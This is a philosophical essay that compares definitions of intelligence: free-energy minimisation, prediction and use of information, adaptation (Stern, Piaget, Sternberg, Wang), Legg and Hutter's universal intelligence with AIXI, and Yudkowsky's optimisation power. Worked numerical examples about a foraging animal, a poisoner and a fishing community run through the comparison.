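Suppose an animal is looking for food that is in one of two equally likely places. It picks up a scent that points to the right place 80 per cent of the time, and the scent points left. The animal had no reason to expect left rather than right, so its surprise is 0.69. If it still believes the places are equally likely, D is 0.22 and free energy is about 0.92. If it now believes there is an 80 per cent probability that the food is on the left, D falls to zero and free energy to 0.69. Changing its beliefs can't reduce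 free energy any further, but the animal can still act to get the observations it expects. For Friston, action serves the same purpose as perception. His *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010) describes the process as approximate Bayesian inference, in which earlier beliefs determine how an ambiguous observation is interpreted.

Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, imagine a dark, empty, soundproof room where a person can predict nearly every sensation. If a mind aimed only to minimise its prediction errors, it ought to love being there, but people find such rooms very unpleasant. Hunger doesn't obviously explain why they leave, since a person who stays can easily predict getting hungrier and hungrier and then dying.

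Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, reply that the agent minimises its errors over the long term. Exploring outside brings surprises now but improves later predictions, so the theory favours curiosity. This is a good answer for an animal that learns where the food is, but it is less convincing for people who dance, ride rollercoasters or give to charity. Sun and Firestone doubt that all such activities improve anyone's predictions.

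The more common reply is that surprise depends on the agent's own model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, an agent has beliefs, some of them innate, about the states it is normally in, such as having enough sugar in its blood. Most agents would therefore be highly surprised to be shut in a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might be content to stay there.

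This explains why people leave the room, but Sun and Firestone worry that it would explain anything people did. On this account, people dance because they predict that they won't sit still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner once said that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding, and the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this kind of explanation fits every possible action.

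If a thirsty woman predicts that she is drinking, she can remove the error by drinking or by changing the prediction. Changing the prediction is easier, so it is also a puzzle why she drinks. We can't easily explain it by saying that she is unable to revise the belief "I drink when I'm thirsty", because people who are fasting or on hunger strike do seem to revise it.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that agents hold some predictions with great confidence even when the evidence is against them. An animal continues to expect adequate glucose during a famine, and the mismatch makes it forage. A hunger striker temporarily holds social or ideological expectations more confidently than bodily ones. They argue that the theory is not empty, because an agent's body and surroundings fix its initial expectations, from which specific forecasts of its behaviour follow.

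That answer is fair if someone specifies the expectations before watching what the animal does. But an expectation that the animal keeps despite the evidence, and acts to fulfil, is very much like a goal. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that their account makes no essential distinction between desires and predictions. The agent leaves the dark room because of its needs, which the theory counts among the agent's predictions. The principle also gives no obvious ranking of intelligence, since a limpet on its rock may meet fewer surprises than a crow, which is the more intelligent animal.

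### Turning information to advantage

Chen also thinks that prediction alone is not enough for intelligence. If two people correctly predict rain but only one takes an umbrella, they are equally good predictors, yet the one who stays dry seems to have done something more intelligent. And if accurate prediction were enough, a weather-forecasting system would be intelligent. He therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, under which intelligence is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

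Chen divides prediction into two kinds. In spontaneous prediction, an agent makes a forecast from what it already knows and revises it as new information arrives, as when someone plans a route through a city. In reactive prediction, the agent responds to a stimulus by recognising a pattern, as when someone sees a truck coming and jumps aside. Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into two parts as well. An agent has to think of possible actions, which is where he places creativity, and judge how good each outcome would be.

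In his example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves the oil presses cheaply, rents them out when everyone needs one, and makes a fortune. Chen counts her as more intelligent because she got more out of the same forecast. But suppose a third person has the same forecast and the same idea but can't afford the deposit. He gains nothing, but being poor doesn't make him less intelligent. As with the person inside the superhuman robot, a fair comparison has to give both agents the same means. Chen's proposed tests do this by putting people and machines in the same simulated world. In one test, the agent has to dry laundry in changeable weather. The tester measures prediction by asking when it would be best to hang the clothes out, and measures benefit by checking how wet they are at the end.

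Gershenson (2021) gives the definition with the fewest conditions in *Intelligence as information processing*. An agent is intelligent if it transforms information to increase its "satisfaction", a number between 0 and 1 for how far it has fulfilled its goals. The information can be inside the agent or in its surroundings, and the agent can be a brain, a swarm or a society. Gershenson borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that the meaning of information lies in how agents use it. An observer decides the agent's goals and boundaries, and Gershenson lists survival, happiness, power and understanding among the possible goals.

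The animal looking for food shows how using information differs from having it. Suppose the food is worth 10 to the animal, which has time for only one trip. Without the scent, it can do no better than choose at random, so its expected gain is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it follows the scent, it finds the food 80 per cent of the time, so its expected gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The scent is therefore worth 3. Decision theorists call this the value of information, meaning how much better an agent can expect to do by its own goals if it learns something before it chooses.

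The amount of information in the scent is a separate question. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured it by the reduction in uncertainty. Before the scent, the animal is uncertain between two equally likely places, which is one bit. Afterwards the probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent, and its remaining uncertainty is

0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

so the scent carries about 0.28 bits. Now suppose the animal gets a different signal, which is right 80 per cent of the time about whether it is raining on the far side of a mountain. If the two kinds of weather there are equally likely, this signal also carries 0.28 bits. It makes no difference to where the animal should look, so it is worth nothing.

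Information about the food can also be worthless if it can't change the animal's choice. If the animal already thinks the food is 90 per cent likely to be on the left, it will go left and expect to gain 9. A scent that points right lowers that probability only to about 69 per cent, so the animal should still go left. The scent carries about a tenth of a bit of information about the food but doesn't raise the animal's expected gain.

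The value of the bits therefore depends on what the agent wants, but their number doesn't. If the food were worth 20, the original scent would still carry 0.28 bits but would be worth 6. At the food's original value, an animal that ignores the scent still gets 5 on average, and one that goes the opposite way gets 2. This suggests a more exact version of the benefit claim, in which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it obtains the value available in the information it has.

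Defining intelligence by the use of information brings in a goal, but not necessarily a good one. Suppose somebody hid the food and then forgot where. If the owner and a thief both value the food at 10 and can make one trip, a clue to its location is worth 3 to either of them. Chen accepts this consequence because he holds that the subject's own values determine what counts as a benefit. Those values may even lead people to harm themselves for the sake of their family, religion or country.

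### Rivers and thermostats

A river responds to the slope and shape of the land, and a thermostat turns a temperature into an instruction to the heater. Both transform information in some sense, so both are intelligent if intelligence is just transforming information. Gershenson's definition doesn't clearly exclude them, because it lets an observer choose a system's goals, and the observer can say that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees. He doesn't mind such cases and finds intelligence in plants and bacterial colonies. But a concept that covers nearly everything isn't very fruitful, and two papers from 2026 try to exclude the trivial systems.

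Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, does it without mentioning goals at all. He defines the "intelligence density" of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

C is the length, in bits, of a full description of the system. N is the number of independent outputs it can produce for different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one hardly helps to predict the other. A river's behaviour on a slope of 31 degrees is almost entirely predictable from its behaviour at 30 degrees, so Choi gives it about one independent output. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the river scores about zero. A simple logic gate can output 0 or 1 and takes about four bits to describe, so it scores log₂(2)/4 = 0.25.

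A set of rules for multiplying on paper takes about 800 bits to describe. There are roughly 10²ⁿ pairs of numbers with n digits each, so the density of the rules is about 6.6n/800, which grows without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi says a system "knows" a subject if its density grows in this way, because a short fixed mechanism then covers an unlimited range of cases. A lookup table, which stores every answer separately, fails because its description has to grow too. He doesn't discuss thermostats, but one that can only switch a heater on or off has two outputs, like the logic gate, so its density doesn't grow.

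Ranking by density gives strange results. By Choi's figures, the logic gate scores higher than the multiplication rules until the numbers reach about thirty digits. He replies that what matters is whether the density grows. But by that test everyone who can multiply with pencil and paper passes, so the measure can't distinguish a great mathematician from an ordinary twelve-year-old in this respect.

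The criterion also fails to exclude everything it should. Choi admits that a truly random source technically meets it, since none of the source's outputs helps to predict the others. He says that correctness then decides whether the outputs are directed at anything, but his formula does not include correctness. The river may meet the criterion too. It scores zero only because Choi describes its output as water flowing downhill. If an observer measured the slope and the speed of the water to n digits, the speeds on unrelated slopes would differ in about n digits, and the same short physical laws would cover every case. By the reasoning Choi applies to multiplication, the river's density would then grow without limit as n increased. He accepts that the measure depends on the level of description and says that the subject under evaluation determines the right level. That subject is obvious for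 multiplication, because people want the products, but for a river somebody has to choose it.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, brings goals in openly. He starts from physics, where crystals, flames and hurricanes all build or maintain order without being intelligent. Several earlier proposals had measured intelligence by what a system learns or achieves for the energy it spends. Djordjevic, who founded a company that makes AI infrastructure tools, argues that such measures need a "usefulness filter". His formula for useful structure is

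C_u = I(M; Z | H)

where I stands for shared information, in bits. M is the system's internal state, Z is the part of the future environment that matters for its survival or goals, and H is what it has sensed and done so far in the present episode. Roughly, C_u is how much the system's stored knowledge tells about things that matter to it, beyond what its recent observations already tell.

He illustrates this with three agents. Each sees two bits, one that determines the safe action and one that is irrelevant. The unit of energy is the minimum physically needed to erase one bit. The last column gives average success across 1,000 environments with different numbers of irrelevant bits.

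| What the agent stores | Useful bits | Energy spent in learning | Useful bits per unit of energy | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant bit | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Both bits | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Only the irrelevant bit | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.00 |

The agent that stores only the irrelevant bit is like the animal with perfect information about the weather behind the mountain. It has learned as many bits as the first agent, using the same resources, but gains no benefit from them.

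The filter handles the thermostat quite well. An ordinary thermostat's state depends only on the temperatures it has just sensed, so it adds nothing to those readings and its C_u is zero. A thermostat that had learned when the family gets up would score a little above zero, which seems right. The filter has more trouble with hurricanes. The warmth inside a hurricane today may help predict the warm water it needs tomorrow, so anyone who declares that its goal is to keep going could find useful information in it. Djordjevic's verbal definition excludes the hurricane because the system must also deploy what it stores, but the formula for C_u doesn't measure whether the system acts on that information. He therefore measures success across environments separately and offers a profile of scores instead of a single ranking.

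Energy seems the least important part of the proposal. If two students learn the same rule equally fast and one uses more energy, nobody would call her less intelligent. Djordjevic treats the energy figure as a measure of learning only, since a system that has finished learning would otherwise score zero. His evidence is also thin so far, because his reported results come from the example with three agents. He proposes comparisons with real machines, animals and groups as future tests.

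Djordjevic excludes more of the trivial systems than Choi does because he lets someone specify what matters to the system. He says physics alone doesn't supply this. For an animal it may be survival, and for a machine it may be whatever its designers want.

### The two cases

The poisoner does well on all three claims. He learned what he needed to know about poisons, predicted what a doctor and a detective would look for, and used that knowledge to gain an inheritance. The facts about the poison may have been worth as much to him as they would be to a doctor trying to save the victim. He also fits one of the informal definitions that Gershenson repeats, "the art of getting away with it". Chen's definition doesn't lower his score either, because he benefits by his own values. Rating him lower would require excluding some benefits, and the idea of using information gives no reason to exclude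 them.

In the fishing community's case, the answer depends on what its members knew and what they could do about it. If nobody connected the smaller fish with the longer trips, the community had the evidence but failed to process it, and its forecast of next year's catch was too high. That failure of prediction can be judged without asking whether the community benefited.

Suppose instead that everyone knew the stock was declining and kept fishing as before. They processed the information and predicted the decline faultlessly. In Djordjevic's terms, they had plenty of useful structure and little success. Whether they failed to use what they knew depends on whether the knowledge could have improved their choice. A single crew may have had no better choice, because its neighbours would catch any fish it spared. In that case, knowing about the decline wouldn't have helped the crew, just as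 the scent couldn't change where the animal looked. It might even have been a reason to fish faster while there were still fish to catch.

The community as a whole did have a better choice if it could agree on a limit and enforce it. It wanted to go on living by the sea, so the same news was very useful to it, and ignoring the news was a failure to use information. This verdict is clearer than the one the problem-solving definitions gave, because the community's own goal determines which information mattered. If its members had cared only about this year's catch, the decline would have been irrelevant to their goal, and by this standard they would have made no mistake.

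## Intelligence as adaptation to the environment

A fishing community that noticed its fish stocks declining and took up mussel farming would have adapted to its circumstances. Many psychologists have thought that intelligence is the ability to adapt, though they have disagreed about what adapts and what it adapts to.

Binet and Simon held that judgment lets a person adapt to the circumstances of practical life. In a passage quoted in New Learning Online's *Binet's Intelligence Test*, they also called judgment good sense, practical sense and initiative, and considered the other intellectual faculties of little importance beside it. In *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence*, the German psychologist William Stern defined intelligence more specifically, as an individual's general capacity "consciously to adjust his thinking to new problems and conditions of life". He also distinguished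 intelligence from emotion and will. Someone who gets used to cold water or learns to bear a bereavement has therefore adapted without showing intelligence in Stern's sense.

Pintner's 1921 definition of intelligence concerns how the whole person adapts to relatively new situations in life, such as a first job or a foreign country. David Wechsler, who designed widely used intelligence tests, described intelligence as acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment. His description allows for changing the environment instead of adapting to it, since that is also a way of dealing with it.

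The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that adaptation goes in both directions. Suppose a two-year-old who has learned to open boxes by pulling up the lid gets a jar with a screw top, and she pulls at that too. Piaget called this assimilation, because she fits a new object into a pattern of action she already has. Pulling doesn't work, and after some fumbling she turns the lid. From then on she looks at a lid before deciding whether to pull or turn. Piaget called this accommodation, because she has changed her pattern to suit the object. In a passage that Legg and Hutter include in their collection, he adds that assimilation is never pure, since taking in anything new changes the pattern a little, as when the child learns to pull harder on a box with a stiff lid.

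Adaptation explains why people who seem clever in one place can be helpless in another. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, Sternberg (2019) describes Yup'ik children in Alaska who can drive a dog sled scores of miles across the frozen tundra to another village, without any obvious landmarks. He thinks most of their teachers would die trying. But a teacher doesn't become less intelligent by moving to Alaska. She is badly adapted to the tundra, but she may still be very good at adapting. If intelligence is adaptation, it should therefore mean the ability to adapt, not being well adapted already.

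### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

The computer scientist Pei Wang has built a detailed theory on this ability. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen reports a 2018 survey in which researchers and engineers rated nine definitions. Wang's definition received the most support, and 56 per cent agreed or strongly agreed with it.

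"Insufficient" means more than "limited". A pocket calculator's memory and speed are limited but sufficient for every sum it accepts, and it rejects the rest. Wang requires an intelligent system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open. A finite system has limited storage and speed, and it has to manage the shortage itself. Wang points out in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* that when a computer's disk is full, the user, not the computer, has to make space for a new file.

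Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment, each with a time limit, even if that is only "as soon as possible". A conventional algorithm that needs three seconds usually gives the user no result after two seconds and no better result after six. A doctor with a bleeding patient can't wait for a fixed procedure to finish and has to act on her best idea so far. Openness means that the information and tasks the system receives can have any content. It must cope with information that contradicts its beliefs and with tasks for which it has no skill.

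Wang says the shortage of knowledge and resources exists when a system starts a task. This is his reply to the objection that any system that completes a task must have had enough of both. He also allows that some tasks are easy. Most adults know exactly how to tie their shoes, for example, so they don't need intelligence to do it.

Legg and Hutter think resource limits don't belong in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This counts against Wang's claim that, of two otherwise equal systems, the one that uses its resources more efficiently is more intelligent, but not against his requirement that an intelligent system be able to cope with scarce resources. Wang points out that a machine with unlimited resources could check every possibility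 and pick the best, which people don't usually consider intelligent.

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean that a system changes its behaviour during its lifetime based on its own experience. An attempt to adapt counts as adaptation even if it fails. A driver who has always found a road clear at seven in the morning is adapting when she takes it, even if new roadworks make her late. Wang sees the opposite of intelligence as an ability that never changes, such as animal instinct. Intelligence is useful in environments that change, but not too fast, because instinct is often simpler and more efficient in a stable environment and neither helps in complete chaos.

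An agent that learns in this way needs to keep track of how well its experience supports each belief. Wang (2012) measures this with two numbers:

frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

Here w is the total amount of evidence about the belief and w⁺ is the amount in its favour. The constant k is the amount of future evidence the agent takes into account. Wang uses k = 1, so the agent compares the cases it has seen with one more case.

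Suppose a crew suspects that a reef has fish after rain, and finds them on three visits out of four. The frequency is 3/4 = 0.75 and the confidence is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. If the crew finds fish on a fifth visit, the frequency rises to 4/5 = 0.80 and the confidence to 5/6, or about 0.83.

Before the fifth visit, the crew could have worked out that finding fish would move the frequency to 0.80 and finding none would move it to 0.60. The difference, 0.20, is 1 minus the confidence. High confidence therefore means that the next case can't change the belief much, not that the belief is close to the truth.

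An experienced crew that has found fish on 75 of 100 visits also has a frequency of 0.75, but its confidence is about 0.99. If the fish leave the reef and the next ten visits fail, the frequency for a crew with only three successes in four earlier visits drops to 3/14, or about 0.21. The experienced crew's frequency drops only to 75/110, or about 0.68, so it still expects to find fish on most visits. These formulas count an old case as heavily as a recent one, so a long run of success makes an agent slow to adapt when the world changes.

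### Cockroaches and tardigrades

Cockroaches have existed for roughly 300 million years. Sternberg concedes that this makes them highly adaptive, at least as a species, though hardly anyone thinks they are very intelligent. Chen adds the examples of viruses that infect several kinds of host, tardigrades (microscopic animals that survive freezing and high pressure) and jumping spiders, which use different movements to catch different prey. If intelligence were only successful adaptation, some of these would count as more intelligent than people.

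Wang's definition excludes most of them. Natural selection produced the cockroach by preserving variations that happened to help, which didn't require any cockroach to learn anything. A tardigrade doesn't learn from experience how to survive freezing. A bacterium that starts digesting a different sugar when its usual one runs out does change during its lifetime, but the response is inherited and is the same every time. A spider that stalks flies the same way all its life is acting on instinct, but if it gets better with practice, Wang would have to count it as slightly intelligent, which doesn't seem absurd.

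Chen also objects that successful adaptation is a result of intelligence and so can't define it, and that defining intelligence as adaptation neglects planning, because adaptation concerns how an agent responds to the environment it is already in. These are good objections to defining intelligence as being well adapted, but they have less force against Wang, who counts the attempt to adapt, whether or not it succeeds, and describes adaptation as using past experience to predict the future.

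However, Wang may have gone too far in setting results aside. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to him, suggests giving task success slightly more weight, because this is closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. Suppose two people move to an unfamiliar city and both revise their route to work every day. One finds a good route within a week, and the other is still getting lost after a year. Both are trying to adapt, and only the results show that one is better at it. Wang says that a system is more intelligent if it adapts faster, other things being equal, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the speed of adaptation without looking at success.

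### Changing the environment instead

Sternberg deals with the cockroach in another way, by distinguishing narrow from broad adaptation. In narrow adaptation, an agent changes itself to fit its environment. Broad adaptation also includes changing the environment to fit the agent, and finding or creating a new one. Someone who moves to a cold town can get used to the cold, insulate the house or move away. Cockroaches can do a little of this, but people can do far more. The idea fits the ordinary use of "intelligence" well, but it doesn't exclude instinct, since termites build elaborate mounds and migrating birds find a new environment twice a year.

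Broad adaptation also needs a standard of success. In narrow adaptation, the standard is whether the agent fits its environment. When the agent can change either itself or its environment, several outcomes may fit equally well. A prisoner might learn to like her cell, persuade the governor to let her have books, or escape. Which of these is the best adaptation depends on what she wants. Adapting well then means getting what one wants in one's circumstances, which is the same as achieving one's goals.

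In his online book, Wang calls intelligence the "experience-driven form of adaptation" and explains it as the ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter regard the ability to adapt as already implicit in the ability to achieve goals. Wang's version remains distinctive because it requires the agent to learn from experience and cope with shortages.

Sternberg keeps adaptation separate from the agent's goals by making biological survival the standard. He asks what intelligence is for, if not adaptation, and thinks that people who hasten their own extinction can't be intelligent in any biological sense, whatever their test scores. But the purpose an ability evolved for doesn't determine what the ability is. A pianist is no less dexterous because human hands didn't evolve to play Chopin. Likewise, a childless mathematician who spends forty years on prime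 numbers may do nothing for the survival of her genes or her species, but hardly anyone would think her less intelligent for that. A survival standard therefore does badly on Carnap's criterion of similarity to ordinary use.

### Whose adaptation, and over what period

A patient who takes antibiotics for an infection that would probably have cleared up anyway loses little and may recover sooner. If millions of patients do the same, the drugs stop working. Sternberg cites antibiotic overuse as an example of people acting against their own survival as a species. He says his argument is the same whether the species or a person's own genes are at risk. But the distinction matters when judging the patient, who may have adapted quite well as an individual.

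Whether the people in the fishery case adapted well also depends on whom we judge and over what period. In the tenth year, with catches still rising, the crews and the community all look well adapted. By the thirtieth, the community has destroyed its livelihood. Yet one crew may have made good money while the fish lasted, sold its boat before the collapse and opened a hotel inland. That crew adapted well throughout, because it exploited one environment and then chose another. The collapse hardly affected the human species as a whole. Stern, Pintner and Wechsler all wrote about individuals, which favours judging the crew, but none of their definitions specifies the period over which to judge it.

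Judged by survival over thirty years, the community adapted badly from the start. Wang's emphasis on the attempt leads to a different verdict. In the early years, all the community's experience supported building better boats, so building them was adaptive even though it ended in disaster. Once the fish were smaller and the trips longer, its experience counted against it, and the community failed to adapt because it carried on as before. Its long record of good catches might explain its slow reaction, as with the veteran crew at the reef, but the failure began when the evidence changed, not when the stock collapsed.

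The poisoner may count as very well adapted. He made his environment suit him by removing one person from it, and he had to act without knowing everything a doctor or detective might notice. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone required intelligent behaviour to be to the individual's advantage "as a social animal", but nobody suspects the poisoner, so he keeps both the money and his place in society. If the standard is the survival of his genes, killing a relative who shares some of them could count against him, but the loss is small if the victim was past having children. If the standard is the survival of the species, one murder makes no difference. He may fall short under Sternberg's theory of adaptive intelligence because its criteria include using one's abilities for a common good, but that criterion is an addition to the idea of adaptation.

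## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

Whether a prisoner has adapted well depends on whether she wants books or freedom, so a definition of intelligence might as well mention goals directly. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, based such a definition on what ten psychologists' definitions had in common, including those of Binet, Pintner, Bingham and Wechsler. In all ten, an individual deals with something outside itself, such as a problem or a situation. The individual can succeed or fail, which implies a goal, but the definitions don't specify the goal. Sternberg, for example, spoke of skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life". The definitions also stress learning and adapting, which implies that the individual can't fully know its surroundings beforehand and has to cope with a range of possibilities. Legg and Hutter combined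 these features by defining intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Reasoning, planning and abstract thought, all of which the fifty-two experts had listed, are missing from it. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities. Another kind of agent might achieve its goals through capacities that people don't have, and it would be no less intelligent. Legg and Hutter also hold that an agent has to be able to use what it knows, since a library would be intelligent if knowledge were enough.

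"Wide" is the weak word in the definition. Chen warns that terms such as "broad" and "deep" make a definition inexact, because people can interpret them as they like. Legg and Hutter's formula specifies which environments count and how much weight each one gets.

### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter use rewards because an agent with a built-in goal would have only that goal, and explaining a goal in words doesn't work with agents that don't understand language, such as cats. A dog trainer uses treats in the same way. The dog always wants treats, but to get them it has to learn whatever trick the trainer has chosen.

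One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, guessing "one" wins half the time and each other guess wins a quarter of the time, so always guessing "one" earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is

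Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, represented by the rule it uses to choose its next action from everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment is computable if a program could work out the probabilities of what happens next. Coin tossing qualifies, because a program can give the odds even though it can't predict the toss. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent would get in that environment on average.

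K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The programs have to run on a particular universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. Legg and Hutter call this the reference machine.

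The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, so an environment of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because they think an intelligent agent prefers the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen, a principle known as Occam's razor. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Under these weights, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

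Because Legg and Hutter's formula weights problems unequally, it also avoids critics' objection that "no free lunch" theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Those theorems imply that no method beats any other when every possible problem counts equally.

The formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random does worse than one that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. But that second agent fails in an environment that rewards it only for alternating between "up" and "down", because it doesn't remember its own last action. An agent with a longer memory succeeds there, but it may sit at the bottom of a playground slide, collecting a small reward for resting, because climbing brings no reward until it slides down. An agent that plans two steps ahead will climb to get the reward for sliding down.

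AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the order, though no computer could run it. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist has mastered the first but achieves nothing in the other two, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

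| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Market | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The generalist scores 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.244. The specialist scores slightly higher because the one task it can do is the simplest.

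Legg and Hutter expect most specialists to score badly across the full range of environments. Chess takes many bits to describe, so their measure gives it little weight, and even perfect play would add little to Deep Blue's score. Deep Blue also scores little in other environments, so they rank it below the agent that keeps a table of rewards. Their measure determines how much skill at chess makes up for ignorance of everything else, which Witmer's definition left open.

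The same arithmetic gives people little credit for running a hospital well, because that task must take far more bits to describe than chess does. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well as people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues conversely that AIXI, which starts without any knowledge of Earth, would do worse here than agents that begin with such knowledge, and that nobody should want to ride in a car it is driving. A definition that might rank a simple learning program near a surgeon is far from ordinary use, so by Carnap's standards it needs a large gain elsewhere to compensate.

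### The choice of machine

The specialist won because the guessing game took 2 bits to describe and the maze took 3. On a different reference machine, perhaps one with a built-in command for drawing mazes, the maze might take 2 bits and the guessing game 3. The specialist's score would then fall to 0.125 while the generalist's stayed at about 0.244, so the generalist would win even though neither agent had changed.

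The choice of machine matters little for Kolmogorov complexity alone. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to any string's complexity. A 100-bit translation program would barely change a complexity of a million bits. But the formula for intelligence uses complexity as an exponent, so an extra 100 bits divides an environment's weight by about 10³⁰.

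Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In one possible environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

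Experience corrects bad starting assumptions in an agent that only makes predictions, because it sees what happens whether or not it was right, but an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from a fixed routine will be punished forever, it won't depart from the routine while the routine yields worthwhile reward, so it never discovers its mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that no theorem can limit the effect of the choice of machine on AIXI in the way that one does for Kolmogorov complexity.

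Legg and Hutter saw part of this problem in 2007. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but found no satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. One attempt was to find a stable probability distribution over machines, based on how easily each machine imitates the others, but no such distribution exists.

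Another idea is to require short translation programs to and from some standard machine. But somebody has to choose the standard, and requiring short translations doesn't exclude the bad machines. One bad machine keeps AIXI to a fixed routine for as long as AIXI expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward from that routine. Ten extra bits are enough for this machine to run the ordinary machine's programs.

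A defender could also point out that the choice of machine matters only when each agent does better than the other in some environment. If the generalist did better than the specialist in all three environments, it would win with any weights. But Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. For every agent, some computable environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes its rival. Every ranking therefore depends on the weights.

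The formula is exact once someone has chosen a machine, but choosing one takes the same judgement about which environments matter as interpreting "wide range" did. Weights based on the situations that people and animals meet would be easier to defend, although the definition would no longer be universal.

### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed measuring a mind by how unlikely its results would be by chance, and he developed the idea a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The method is to rank all possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and compare that number with the total:

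optimisation power = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Suppose someone wants ten coins on a table to show heads. The coins have 1,024 possible arrangements. If she gets all ten heads, only that arrangement is at least as good, so her optimisation power is log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. If she gets nine, eleven arrangements are at least as good, and her optimisation power drops to log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits. If she had wanted all tails and got ten heads, every arrangement would be at least as good, and her optimisation power would be 0 bits.

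An observer therefore has to know what the agent wants, and may have to infer it from what the agent does. Yudkowsky allows this only if referring to goals makes predictions simpler. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to doesn't simplify the prediction. His condition is stricter than Gershenson's rule, under which an observer can assign goals to a thermostat.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting small targets in many fields without using extravagant resources. He distinguishes this from optimisation power alone. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work, whereas a person can watch both and learn to build either. The efficiency condition keeps natural selection from counting as very intelligent. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he argues that human engineers with 3.85 billion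 years and as many experiments as natural selection had would have produced far better designs.

The number of bits also depends on what counts as a possible outcome. The three-disc Tower of Hanoi has 27 legal states, one of which is the goal, so reaching it takes about 4.8 bits. If the possible outcomes are instead the 1,086 legal seven-move sequences, only one of which reaches the goal, the same solution takes about 10.1 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, assumes a default distribution over outcomes, such as the one expected if the agent did nothing. Choosing that distribution is much like choosing a reference machine, though people can often agree more easily on what would happen to ten coins, or to a fishing village, if nobody intervened than on which machine to use.

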